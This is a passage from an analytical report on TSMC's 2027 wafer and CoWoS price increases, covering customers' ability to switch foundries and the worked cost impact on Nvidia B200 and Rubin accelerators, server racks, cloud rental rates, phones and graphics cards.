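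The need to keep customers' trust better explains why TSMC does not charge AI customers more. A designer chooses a process node years before its chip goes on sale, and often before it knows the price. Designers are already preparing products for A14, which will not enter volume production until 2028. If TSMC doubled the price once these designers could no longer switch, it would earn more for a few years, but every customer would have a strong reason to give its next design to another manufacturer.

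A hypothetical customer spends $1 billion a year on wafers. Moving its designs to another foundry would cost $500 million, and that foundry charges what TSMC did before the increase. After a 10% increase, moving would save $100 million a year and take five years to pay for itself, so the customer would be unhappy but stay with TSMC. After a 50% increase, moving would pay for itself in one year.

TSMC can also raise prices further by doing so in steps. It reportedly told customers to expect higher prices every year from 2026 to 2029. Four annual increases of 5% would raise prices by 22% in total, and four of 10% would raise them by 46%. 박 reports that TSMC preferred gradual increases to a single large one out of consideration for its customers. Smaller steps also let TSMC stop if demand weakens or a rival improves.

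### Whether customers can go to Samsung, Intel or Terafab

Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives to TSMC for advanced chips outside China. On the July call, an analyst noted that Samsung can fund factories with its large profits from memory and that Intel has the US government's support. In April, Wei called Intel a formidable competitor, though it is also a TSMC customer.

The main argument for TSMC's bargaining power is Wei's claim that changing foundries takes about five years.

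Five years is plausible for a customer that needs a foundry to build a factory for it. By Wei's estimates, construction and ramp-up take three to five years, and some of the design work can happen during that time. A foundry with a finished process and free machines could start much sooner. TrendForce estimated that moving a mature chip would take nearly a year from tape-out to mass production. Advanced chips take longer to design and test, but the five-year figure seems to include time for building capacity, which a customer might not always have to wait for.

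Analysts on the April call raised two cases from 2026 that offer some evidence. A J.P. Morgan analyst said Tesla had signed deals with Samsung a few months earlier. A Needham analyst said Samsung also makes the LPU, an AI chip Nvidia gained through an acquisition, and that this might be Samsung's first real progress in AI chips.

Tesla's deals show that a large company can give Samsung new work without leaving TSMC. Wei said Tesla was still a TSMC customer. In November, TechSpot reported that investors expected GUC, which orders wafers from TSMC, to earn revenue from Tesla's AI5 chip in 2027. Tesla appears to be using both foundries, which gives it some protection against higher prices and shortages at either.

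The LPU is weaker evidence of switching, because Samsung was already its foundry before Nvidia acquired it. If anything, it supports Wei, because Nvidia did not immediately move the chip to TSMC despite being one of TSMC's largest customers. Wei said that TSMC was working with the customer on the next generation of the LPU. The natural time to change foundries is when a company designs a new product, because it has to do much of the design work anyway.

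TSMC shows little sign so far of losing business overall. Its share of foundry revenue reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, though orders that customers place with rivals now would take a few years to affect that figure. The J.P. Morgan analyst also thought that customers were leaving mostly because TSMC was short of capacity, not for other reasons such as price. If so, building more factories would do more to keep them than lowering prices.

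A rival with a lower yield also has to charge less per wafer. If 80% of a customer's dies work at TSMC and 60% would work at another foundry, the other foundry's wafer must cost 25% less for each good die to cost the same. After TSMC raises its price by 10%, that wafer needs to cost only 17.5% less than TSMC's old price. These yields are hypothetical, but with a gap this large, a 10% increase helps a rival without fully making up for its lower yield.

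Terafab, a chip manufacturing project that Tesla and SpaceX started, could have given customers a new alternative to TSMC. When asked about it in April, Wei warned that there were no shortcuts in the foundry business. By October, according to 张, TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. Wei said that several forms of cooperation were possible but that TSMC would have to operate the factory. The talks may fail, but if they succeed on those terms, Terafab would add capacity without giving customers another foundry to bargain with.

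*TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources heard a change of tone on that October call, with TSMC asserting its bargaining power more explicitly. Wei also said that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others. In April he told analysts that the company planned its capacity around customers' demand, not competitors, but by July he said that it always considered competition. TSMC seems confident about the next few years but less willing to take later years for granted.

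### Intel's packaging

Customers have a more immediate alternative to TSMC for packaging than for wafers. They can have TSMC make the dies and Intel package them, without redoing the whole design for another foundry's process. Intel's EMIB-T joins dies through small silicon bridges set into the base of the package, while common versions of TSMC's CoWoS place a much larger interposer under the dies.

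Wei said in July that he welcomed EMIB-T. While TSMC is short of packaging capacity, it can sell an additional die for each one that Intel packages. In the short term, EMIB-T may strengthen TSMC's position in wafers by removing one reason customers might order fewer. It should weaken TSMC's position in packaging if Intel can supply large volumes.

An analyst asked whether packaging could help Intel win wafer orders later. Wei replied that the two businesses were different, and that otherwise ASE, a packaging company, would also compete in wafers. The comparison is not very reassuring, because Intel has advanced wafer factories and ASE does not. A customer that has worked with Intel's engineers for several years and received its packages on time may be more willing to try Intel's wafers. Wei says TSMC is currently the only company mass-producing packages as large as its own, which are about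 five times the area a lithography machine can print at once.

### How Intel and other rivals may respond

TSMC's increase may also allow its rivals to charge more. Li (2026) reports in *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* that the news prompted discussion about whether Intel and other chip companies could more freely adjust their own prices. Intel had already raised its PC and server processor prices, citing demand.

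Intel would benefit as both a processor maker and a foundry. AMD, its main competitor in these processors, buys wafers from TSMC. If each AMD processor costs $7 more to make and AMD raises its price by that much, Intel can raise its own price by $7 without becoming less competitive. Intel also buys some wafers from TSMC, so its own higher costs would offset part of this gain. As a foundry, Intel could charge up to 10% more for its wafers and remain as competitive with TSMC as before.

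If Samsung and Intel also raise their prices, customers gain less by leaving TSMC. But they may keep their prices down to win customers, especially if they have unused factory capacity. That would be a greater threat to TSMC, though it would take several years to have much effect.

### Growth from volume

TSMC's growth depends much more on the number and type of wafers it sells than on annual price increases. It expects revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026. If its average price for the same wafer rose by 3% to 10%, revenue would still grow by about 31% to 40% from higher volume and newer nodes alone.

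In July, analysts similarly expected higher volume and fuller factories to drive growth more than price. Qasim and Tyagi found that second-quarter wafer shipments were 4.8% above analysts' average forecast, but the average selling price was below forecast. The analysts' revised estimates covered the third quarter and the whole of 2026, so they give little indication of the effect of a price increase in January 2027.

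This gives TSMC another reason not to push customers too far. At a 66% margin, a 10% price increase raises its gross profit on a $100 wafer from $66 to $76. TSMC would lose that gain if customers moved about 13% of their wafers elsewhere, assuming it saved the full cost of making them. Because TSMC pays for its machines even when they are idle, a loss of as little as 9% could cancel the gain. During a shortage, another customer would take the wafers immediately. If demand dips before 2030, as Wei admits it might, TSMC may have to leave those machines idle.

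## What the increases add to the cost of AI hardware

A 10% rise in wafer prices adds about $120 to the production cost of a B200, an Nvidia AI processor that sells for $30,000 to $40,000. Nvidia and TSMC do not publish what the chip costs to make, so this figure is based on rough outside estimates. The estimates still leave little doubt that memory is adding far more to the price of AI servers than the rise in wafer prices will.

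### The parts of an accelerator

An AI accelerator such as the B200 has one or more logic dies, which do the calculations, packaged with memory and mounted on a circuit board. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, breaks down the B200's production cost in *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*.

| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost | What it pays for |
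|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | $2,900 | 192 GB at about $15 per GB |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | Joining the dies and memory with TSMC's CoWoS-L method |
| Packaging losses | $1,000 | Dies and memory lost when a package fails |
| Logic dies | $900 | Two dies of about 800 mm² each |
| Board, power delivery, assembly and testing | About $500 | What remains of the $6,400 |

The packaging losses are the least certain item, with a range of $420 to $1,700. When a package fails its test, the dies and memory inside it are lost. A loss of $1,000 on $3,800 of parts implies that roughly 80% of packages work. Most of that loss is memory. Including their shares of the loss, memory costs about $3,600 per working B200, or 56% of the total, and the logic dies cost nearly $1,200, or 18%.

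The B200 is fairly typical. Across the AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of component spending in the last quarter of 2025, packaging 15%, logic dies 13% and everything else 10%. Memory's share rose from 52% at the start of 2024, while the share for logic dies barely changed. With these shares, a 10% rise in wafer prices would add 1.3% to 1.8% to the cost of making an accelerator.

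### The wafer increase on one accelerator

Epoch AI assumes a wafer price of $17,000 for the B200's 4nm process and a die yield between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%. A wafer holds about 60 dies of this size, so:

60 × 0.60 = 36 working dies

$17,000 / 36 = $472 per working die

2 × $472 = $944 per accelerator

If 80% of packages work, the wafer cost per working accelerator is $944 / 0.80 = $1,181. The price increases apply to that amount.

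| Wafer price increase | Added cost per B200 | Share of the $6,400 production cost | Share of a $35,000 selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $59 | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 10% | $118 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 25% | $295 | 4.6% | 0.8% |

The 25% row applies only to wafers ordered beyond the agreed volume. A designer that buys a fifth of its wafers that way pays at most 13% more on average, which adds about $153 per accelerator.

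Yield changes the dollar amounts considerably, but they remain small next to the selling price.

| Share of dies that work | Added by 5% | Added by 10% | Added by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $89 | $177 | $443 |
| 50% | $71 | $142 | $354 |
| 60% | $59 | $118 | $295 |
| 70% | $51 | $101 | $253 |

A 10% increase adds $218 at the bottom of Epoch AI's ranges, where 40% of dies and 65% of packages work, and $85 at the top, where 70% of dies and 95% of packages work. The wafer price matters less, since the same increase adds $111 at $16,000 per wafer and $139 at $20,000.

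Better packaging could more than offset the price increase. If the share of working packages rose from 80% to 85%, Nvidia would lose fewer dies and less memory, saving about $280 per accelerator. That is more than twice what a 10% increase in wafer prices would cost it.

Cloud companies mostly buy complete servers. One of Nvidia's largest current systems, the GB300 NVL72, is a rack with 72 GPUs. Morgan Stanley puts its price at about $4 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. If a 10% increase in wafer prices adds $118 to the cost of making each GPU, it adds about $8,500 to the cost of the rack, or 0.2% of its price. A 25% increase adds about $21,000, or 0.5%. These figures leave out the rack's CPUs and networking chips. Even if the wafers for those chips cost as much as the wafers for the GPUs, which is probably an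 overestimate, a 10% increase would add only 0.4%.

Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, moves to the more expensive 3nm process. Assuming two dies of the same size, the same yields and a $20,000 wafer, a 10% increase adds $139 per GPU and a 25% increase adds $347. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to charge large cloud companies $55,000 for each Rubin GPU, so even the 25% increase comes to 0.6% of the price. Yields may be lower on the newer process, but they would have to be several times lower for the increase to become a significant share of the GPU's price.

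### The reported CoWoS increase

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (27 October 2026) relays a TrendForce report that TSMC might charge up to 20% more for CoWoS, its main method of packaging AI chips. TrendForce cited supply chain sources and local media, and TSMC has not confirmed the plan. 东方财富网's *涨价来了！台积电CoWoS拟提价10%~20% AI 封测产能紧缺 客户优先保交期* (2026) gives a range of 10% to 20%.

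The B200's packaging costs about $1,100, so a 10% increase in packaging prices would add $110 to the cost of each B200. A 20% increase, the top of the range, would add $220, nearly twice as much as a 10% rise in wafer prices. Together, the 20% packaging increase and the 10% wafer increase would add $338, or 5.3% of the production cost.

Epoch AI had to estimate the $1,100 indirectly. It estimated Nvidia's probable share of TSMC's packaging revenue and divided that by the number of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. An error in Nvidia's share would change the added cost in proportion. It is also unclear whether the CoWoS increase would be added to the base increase that Nikkei reported in July, or whether those talks already covered packaging prices for some AI customers.

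Packaging is scarce partly because packages are getting larger and holding more memory, which makes them slower to produce and test, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026). New machines take six to eight months to arrive, and a new packaging plant needs three years to reach full output. TSMC is aiming for a capacity of 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites analysts' estimates of 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026, so TSMC would have to roughly double its capacity within a year.

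Larger packages will also raise costs, even if TSMC's prices do not change. Customers pay for packaging by the wafer, as they do for dies, and TSMC is developing a package with 80% more area than its largest today. At the same price per wafer, the new package would cost at least 80% more. It would also hold more processors and memory, so the cost of a given amount of computing need not rise nearly as much.

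### The cost of memory

Memory costs about $3,600 per working B200. A 3.3% rise in HBM prices would therefore add $118, as much as the whole wafer price increase.

| Price change | Added cost per B200 |
|---|---|
| Wafers, 10% | $118 |
| CoWoS, 20% | $220 |
| HBM, 10% | $360 |
| HBM, 100% | $3,600 |

The last row is more plausible than it looks. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that the investment bank Bernstein thinks HBM4, the memory used in Rubin, could cost $53 per GB in 2027, about three times the earlier price. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM4, so its memory would cost about $15,000 instead of $5,000. The extra $10,000 is around 70 times what a 10% wafer price increase adds.

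Bernstein puts the price of a complete Rubin rack at $9.1 million, against Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million. HBM4 at the higher price would account for only about $0.7 million of the difference. The rest may come from Nvidia's markup on the memory or other differences between the two estimates. PC Gamer notes that Morgan Stanley's figure is what cloud companies pay, so it already includes Nvidia's profit.

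Even on Morgan Stanley's lower estimate, memory makes up about $2 million, or 26%, of the price of a Rubin rack, compared with 9% for the previous generation, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. Memory therefore accounts for about $1.6 million of the $3.8 million increase in the price of a rack between the two generations. Outlets disagree on whether the $2 million includes HBM4 or only the CPUs' memory and the flash storage, so the full cost of memory could be higher. By comparison, a 10% increase in wafer prices adds about $10,000 to the cost of the same rack's GPUs.

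A separate breakdown covers the Vera Rubin Superchip, a board with two GPUs and one CPU. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* lists a total cost of $38,902, of which memory makes up $24,297, or 62%. The memory total includes the $4,943 of HBM4 only once, although that cost is described as "per GPU" and the board has two GPUs. Counting it twice would raise memory's share to 67%. Either way, a 10% increase in wafer prices for both GPUs adds less than 1% to the cost of the board.

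Nvidia can save far more by using less memory than by negotiating with TSMC. TrendForce reports that Nvidia may halve the memory attached to Rubin's CPUs, because the three big memory makers can supply only about 60% of what it needs. A brokerage estimates that this would cut the cost of that memory from about $1.2 million to $586,000 per rack.

*Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026) reports that companies that assemble Nvidia's servers have told large buyers that prices will rise by more than 15% in many cases on systems shipped early in 2027. The increase varies with the chip generation and the amount of memory. A 15% increase on a $4 million rack is $600,000, about 70 times the $8,500 that a 10% increase in wafer prices adds to the cost of the GPUs.

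The server price increases and TSMC's new wafer prices should take effect at about the same time, so a buyer who pays 15% more for a server in February may blame TSMC, even though nearly all of the increase would have happened anyway.

Memory prices may not ease soon. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027. TweakTown reports that contract prices for DRAM, the type of memory chip used to build HBM, are expected to rise 13% to 18% in the third quarter of 2026. This rate does not apply directly to HBM buyers, who negotiate their own contracts. Gartner (2026) forecasts that total memory revenue will grow from $837 billion in 2026 to more than $1 trillion in 2027. That increase of at least $163 billion, which reflects higher volumes as well as higher prices, is nearly as large as TSMC's entire annual revenue.

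### An estimate from TSMC's revenue

The cost per chip depends on guesses about yields and wafer prices. TSMC's accounts offer a check that needs neither. HPC brought in 68% of its $46.7 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so an increase of 10% on all of it would come to:

$46.7 billion × 0.68 × 0.10 = $3.2 billion a quarter

That is $12.7 billion a year, an upper bound for the base increase at that volume, because some customers will pay closer to 5% and HPC includes many chips not used for AI. The surcharge would add to this but should bring in far less.

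But volume will change. TSMC expects fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion, according to 张. TrendForce expects AI server shipments to grow by 36%. If HPC volume grew at the same rate in 2027, the upper bound would be $17 billion.

The price increases can be compared with what cloud companies plan to spend. Their own guidance covers only 2026, when Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). For 2027, TrendForce's forecast covers nine American and Chinese companies, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Gibson's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026) reports a forecast by S&P Global Ratings for six companies, including Oracle and SpaceX. The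 lowest 2027 forecast is the analysts' consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

| Forecast | Spending in 2027 | $12.7 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | More than $1.5 trillion | 0.8% |
| S&P Global Ratings | More than $1.3 trillion | 1.0% |
| Consensus (Vanguard) | About $1.1 trillion | 1.2% |

The forecasts differ by $400 billion, over 30 times the upper bound. Nobody could detect the effect of TSMC's increase in the 2027 totals.

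Cloud companies may, however, pay more than the extra TSMC receives, because chip designers add their own profit. If every designer kept a gross margin of 75% on the additional cost, buyers would pay $51 billion more, or 3.4% of TrendForce's figure. The actual increase should be well below $51 billion, because few designers earn margins that high and the $12.7 billion is too high for AI chips alone.

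Calculating from spending on chip components gives a much smaller amount. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $52 billion on AI chip components in 2025. Logic dies were about 13% of that, or $7 billion, so a 10% increase would have cost $0.7 billion. This is lower because it covers only the logic dies in AI accelerators, while TSMC's HPC revenue also includes packaging, server CPUs and networking chips. AI spending has also grown quickly since 2025. The cost to AI companies in 2027 should lie between the two estimates, probably at several billion dollars.

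Other cost increases are already larger. Microsoft alone attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion spending outlook to more expensive components, according to TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026). That is about twice the upper bound on what TSMC's price increases would add for all its HPC customers.

TrendForce's server forecasts imply an even larger price effect. It expects AI server revenue to rise from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). With 36% more shipments, the average revenue per server would have to rise by about 41%:

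(920 / 479) / 1.36 = 1.41

Part of this comes from customers buying larger and more capable systems. TrendForce also blames component shortages and higher component prices, especially for memory. Even at its upper bound, TSMC's base increase would equal only 1.4% of the 2027 server revenue.

Deloitte puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, about 60% of it for servers. If a 10% wafer increase raised server prices by 0.2%, the data centre would cost about $46 million more. The 15% rise in server prices that Nvidia's customers expect would add $3.4 billion.

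### Who bears the cost

Nvidia could absorb the increase without much trouble. Analysts expect Nvidia to account for about $33 billion of TSMC's revenue in 2026, or 22%, according to a CNBC report relayed by TrendForce. A 10% increase on that amount would cost Nvidia $3.3 billion a year. Nvidia's revenue was $81.6 billion in one quarter of early 2026, so at that rate the increase would lower its gross margin by about one percentage point, from 75% to 74%, and by less as revenue grows.

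Nvidia probably won't absorb the cost, though. It could have absorbed the higher cost of memory, but buyers are still facing higher server prices. Bernstein also expects Nvidia to pass on the price of HBM4. To keep a 75% margin on an extra $118 of cost, Nvidia would have to charge $472 more per B200, or 1.2% to 1.6% of the selling price. It should have no difficulty getting that, because customers are waiting for chips.

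Some cloud companies avoid part of Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips. TSMC's increase raises what they pay per chip by a larger percentage than it does for Nvidia's customers, but by fewer dollars. For a chip that cost the same to make as a B200, a cloud company buying at cost would pay $118 more, compared with $472 more if it bought from Nvidia and Nvidia raised its price to protect its margin. In practice, these companies usually work with a partner such as Broadcom, Marvell or Alchip, which adds its own profit. They still save many times more by not buying Nvidia's chips than TSMC's increase adds, so the increase gives them little reason to stop designing their own.

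Getting enough memory is a bigger problem for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Ford and King write that these companies' in-house chip programmes will depend on supply from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. According to TweakTown, Nvidia has signed multi-year agreements with two of those suppliers. The agreements would protect Nvidia from shortages more than they would protect its customers from higher prices.

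Smaller AI chip firms could lose the most margin. The table compares two designers whose chips both cost $6,400 to make. One sells its chip for $35,000, roughly Nvidia's price, and the other sells its chip for $8,000, a gross margin of 20%. Each row shows how many percentage points of margin the designer loses if it does not raise its price.

| Cost increase | Chip sold for $35,000 | Chip sold for $8,000 |
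|---|---|---|
| Wafers, 10% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Wafers, 25% | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| CoWoS, 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| HBM, 10% | 1.0 | 4.5 |

If the small firm bought all its wafers as extra orders and also paid the higher CoWoS and HBM prices, its margin would fall from 20% to about 9%. Few firms would face all of these increases at once, but a small firm is more likely to exceed its forecast, has less influence over suppliers and must match the prices of larger competitors. The increases could determine whether such a firm makes a profit, while they would barely affect Nvidia.

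Liu reports in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* that many cloud providers have raised prices for AI developers because servers cost more. The following estimate of how much TSMC might add assumes that a provider keeps a GPU for four years and rents it out 70% of the time, or about 24,500 hours. An extra $472 on the purchase price adds 2 cents per GPU per hour, and a 15% increase on a $4 million rack adds 34 cents.

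A provider whose GPUs are fully booked can raise its rates by as much as customers will pay, which may be more or less than its costs have risen. If supply caught up with demand, competition would tie rates more closely to costs, and providers would be more likely to pass those 2 cents on to developers.

### Phones, graphics cards and other electronics

Tom's Hardware wrote in July that TSMC's increases would make almost all electronics more expensive. Prices probably will rise well beyond AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, so most of those wafers went into phones, PCs and other products. Apple alone probably bought more 3nm wafers than the four big AI chip designers combined. Mature nodes also supply chips for cars, televisions and appliances.

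The dollar amounts are small. The processor in the iPhone 16 cost about $45 in 2024, out of $416 for all the phone's parts, according to DigiTimes figures in Wccftech's *TSMC Reportedly Hikes Prices For Apple’s A16, A17, A18, A19, M3, M4*. A 10% increase on the full $45 would add $4.50, which is 1.1% of the parts cost and 0.6% of the phone's $799 price. If Apple kept the same ratio of price to parts cost, the phone would cost about $9 more.

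Some reports give much higher figures for Apple. TrendForce cites an estimate from the Chinese site MyDrivers that the new A20 Pro processor could cost Apple $10 to $20 more. TSMC's annual increase may be the smaller part of that, because the estimate includes the move from 3nm to 2nm, which alone adds about $20 to a 100 mm² die at the rumoured wafer prices. MyDrivers also suggests that Apple might have to pay the HPC surcharge, which seems unlikely for a phone chip. Wccftech cites an even higher China Times figure of $280 for a 2nm chip. With 512 working dies per wafer, that would imply a wafer price of more than $143,000, nearly five times the usual estimate.

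The increases affect graphics cards more because they use larger dies. About 152 dies of 380 mm² fit on a $17,000 wafer, and if 80% work, each working die costs $140. A 10% increase adds $14, or 2.3% of the price of a hypothetical $600 card. A designer that wanted to keep a 50% margin would charge $28 more. Ford and King note that Nvidia had raised its graphics card prices by August 2026, which was months before TSMC's new prices were due.

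The increase adds very little to the cost of products that use cheap chips. If a $200 television contained ten of the $1.00 chips from the mature-node example, each with $0.30 of wafer cost, a 10% increase in wafer prices would add 30 cents to its cost, or 0.15% of its price.

TSMC's increase is one of several along the supply chain. TrendForce reports that packaging and testing companies have also raised their prices, and it expects TSMC's increase to set off another round of increases by chip designers. If several suppliers each add 1% or 2% to the cost of a device, the total becomes noticeable. Memory has already had that effect. Even before TSMC's 2027 increase, Apple and Qualcomm both said that chip shortages had forced them to charge more.
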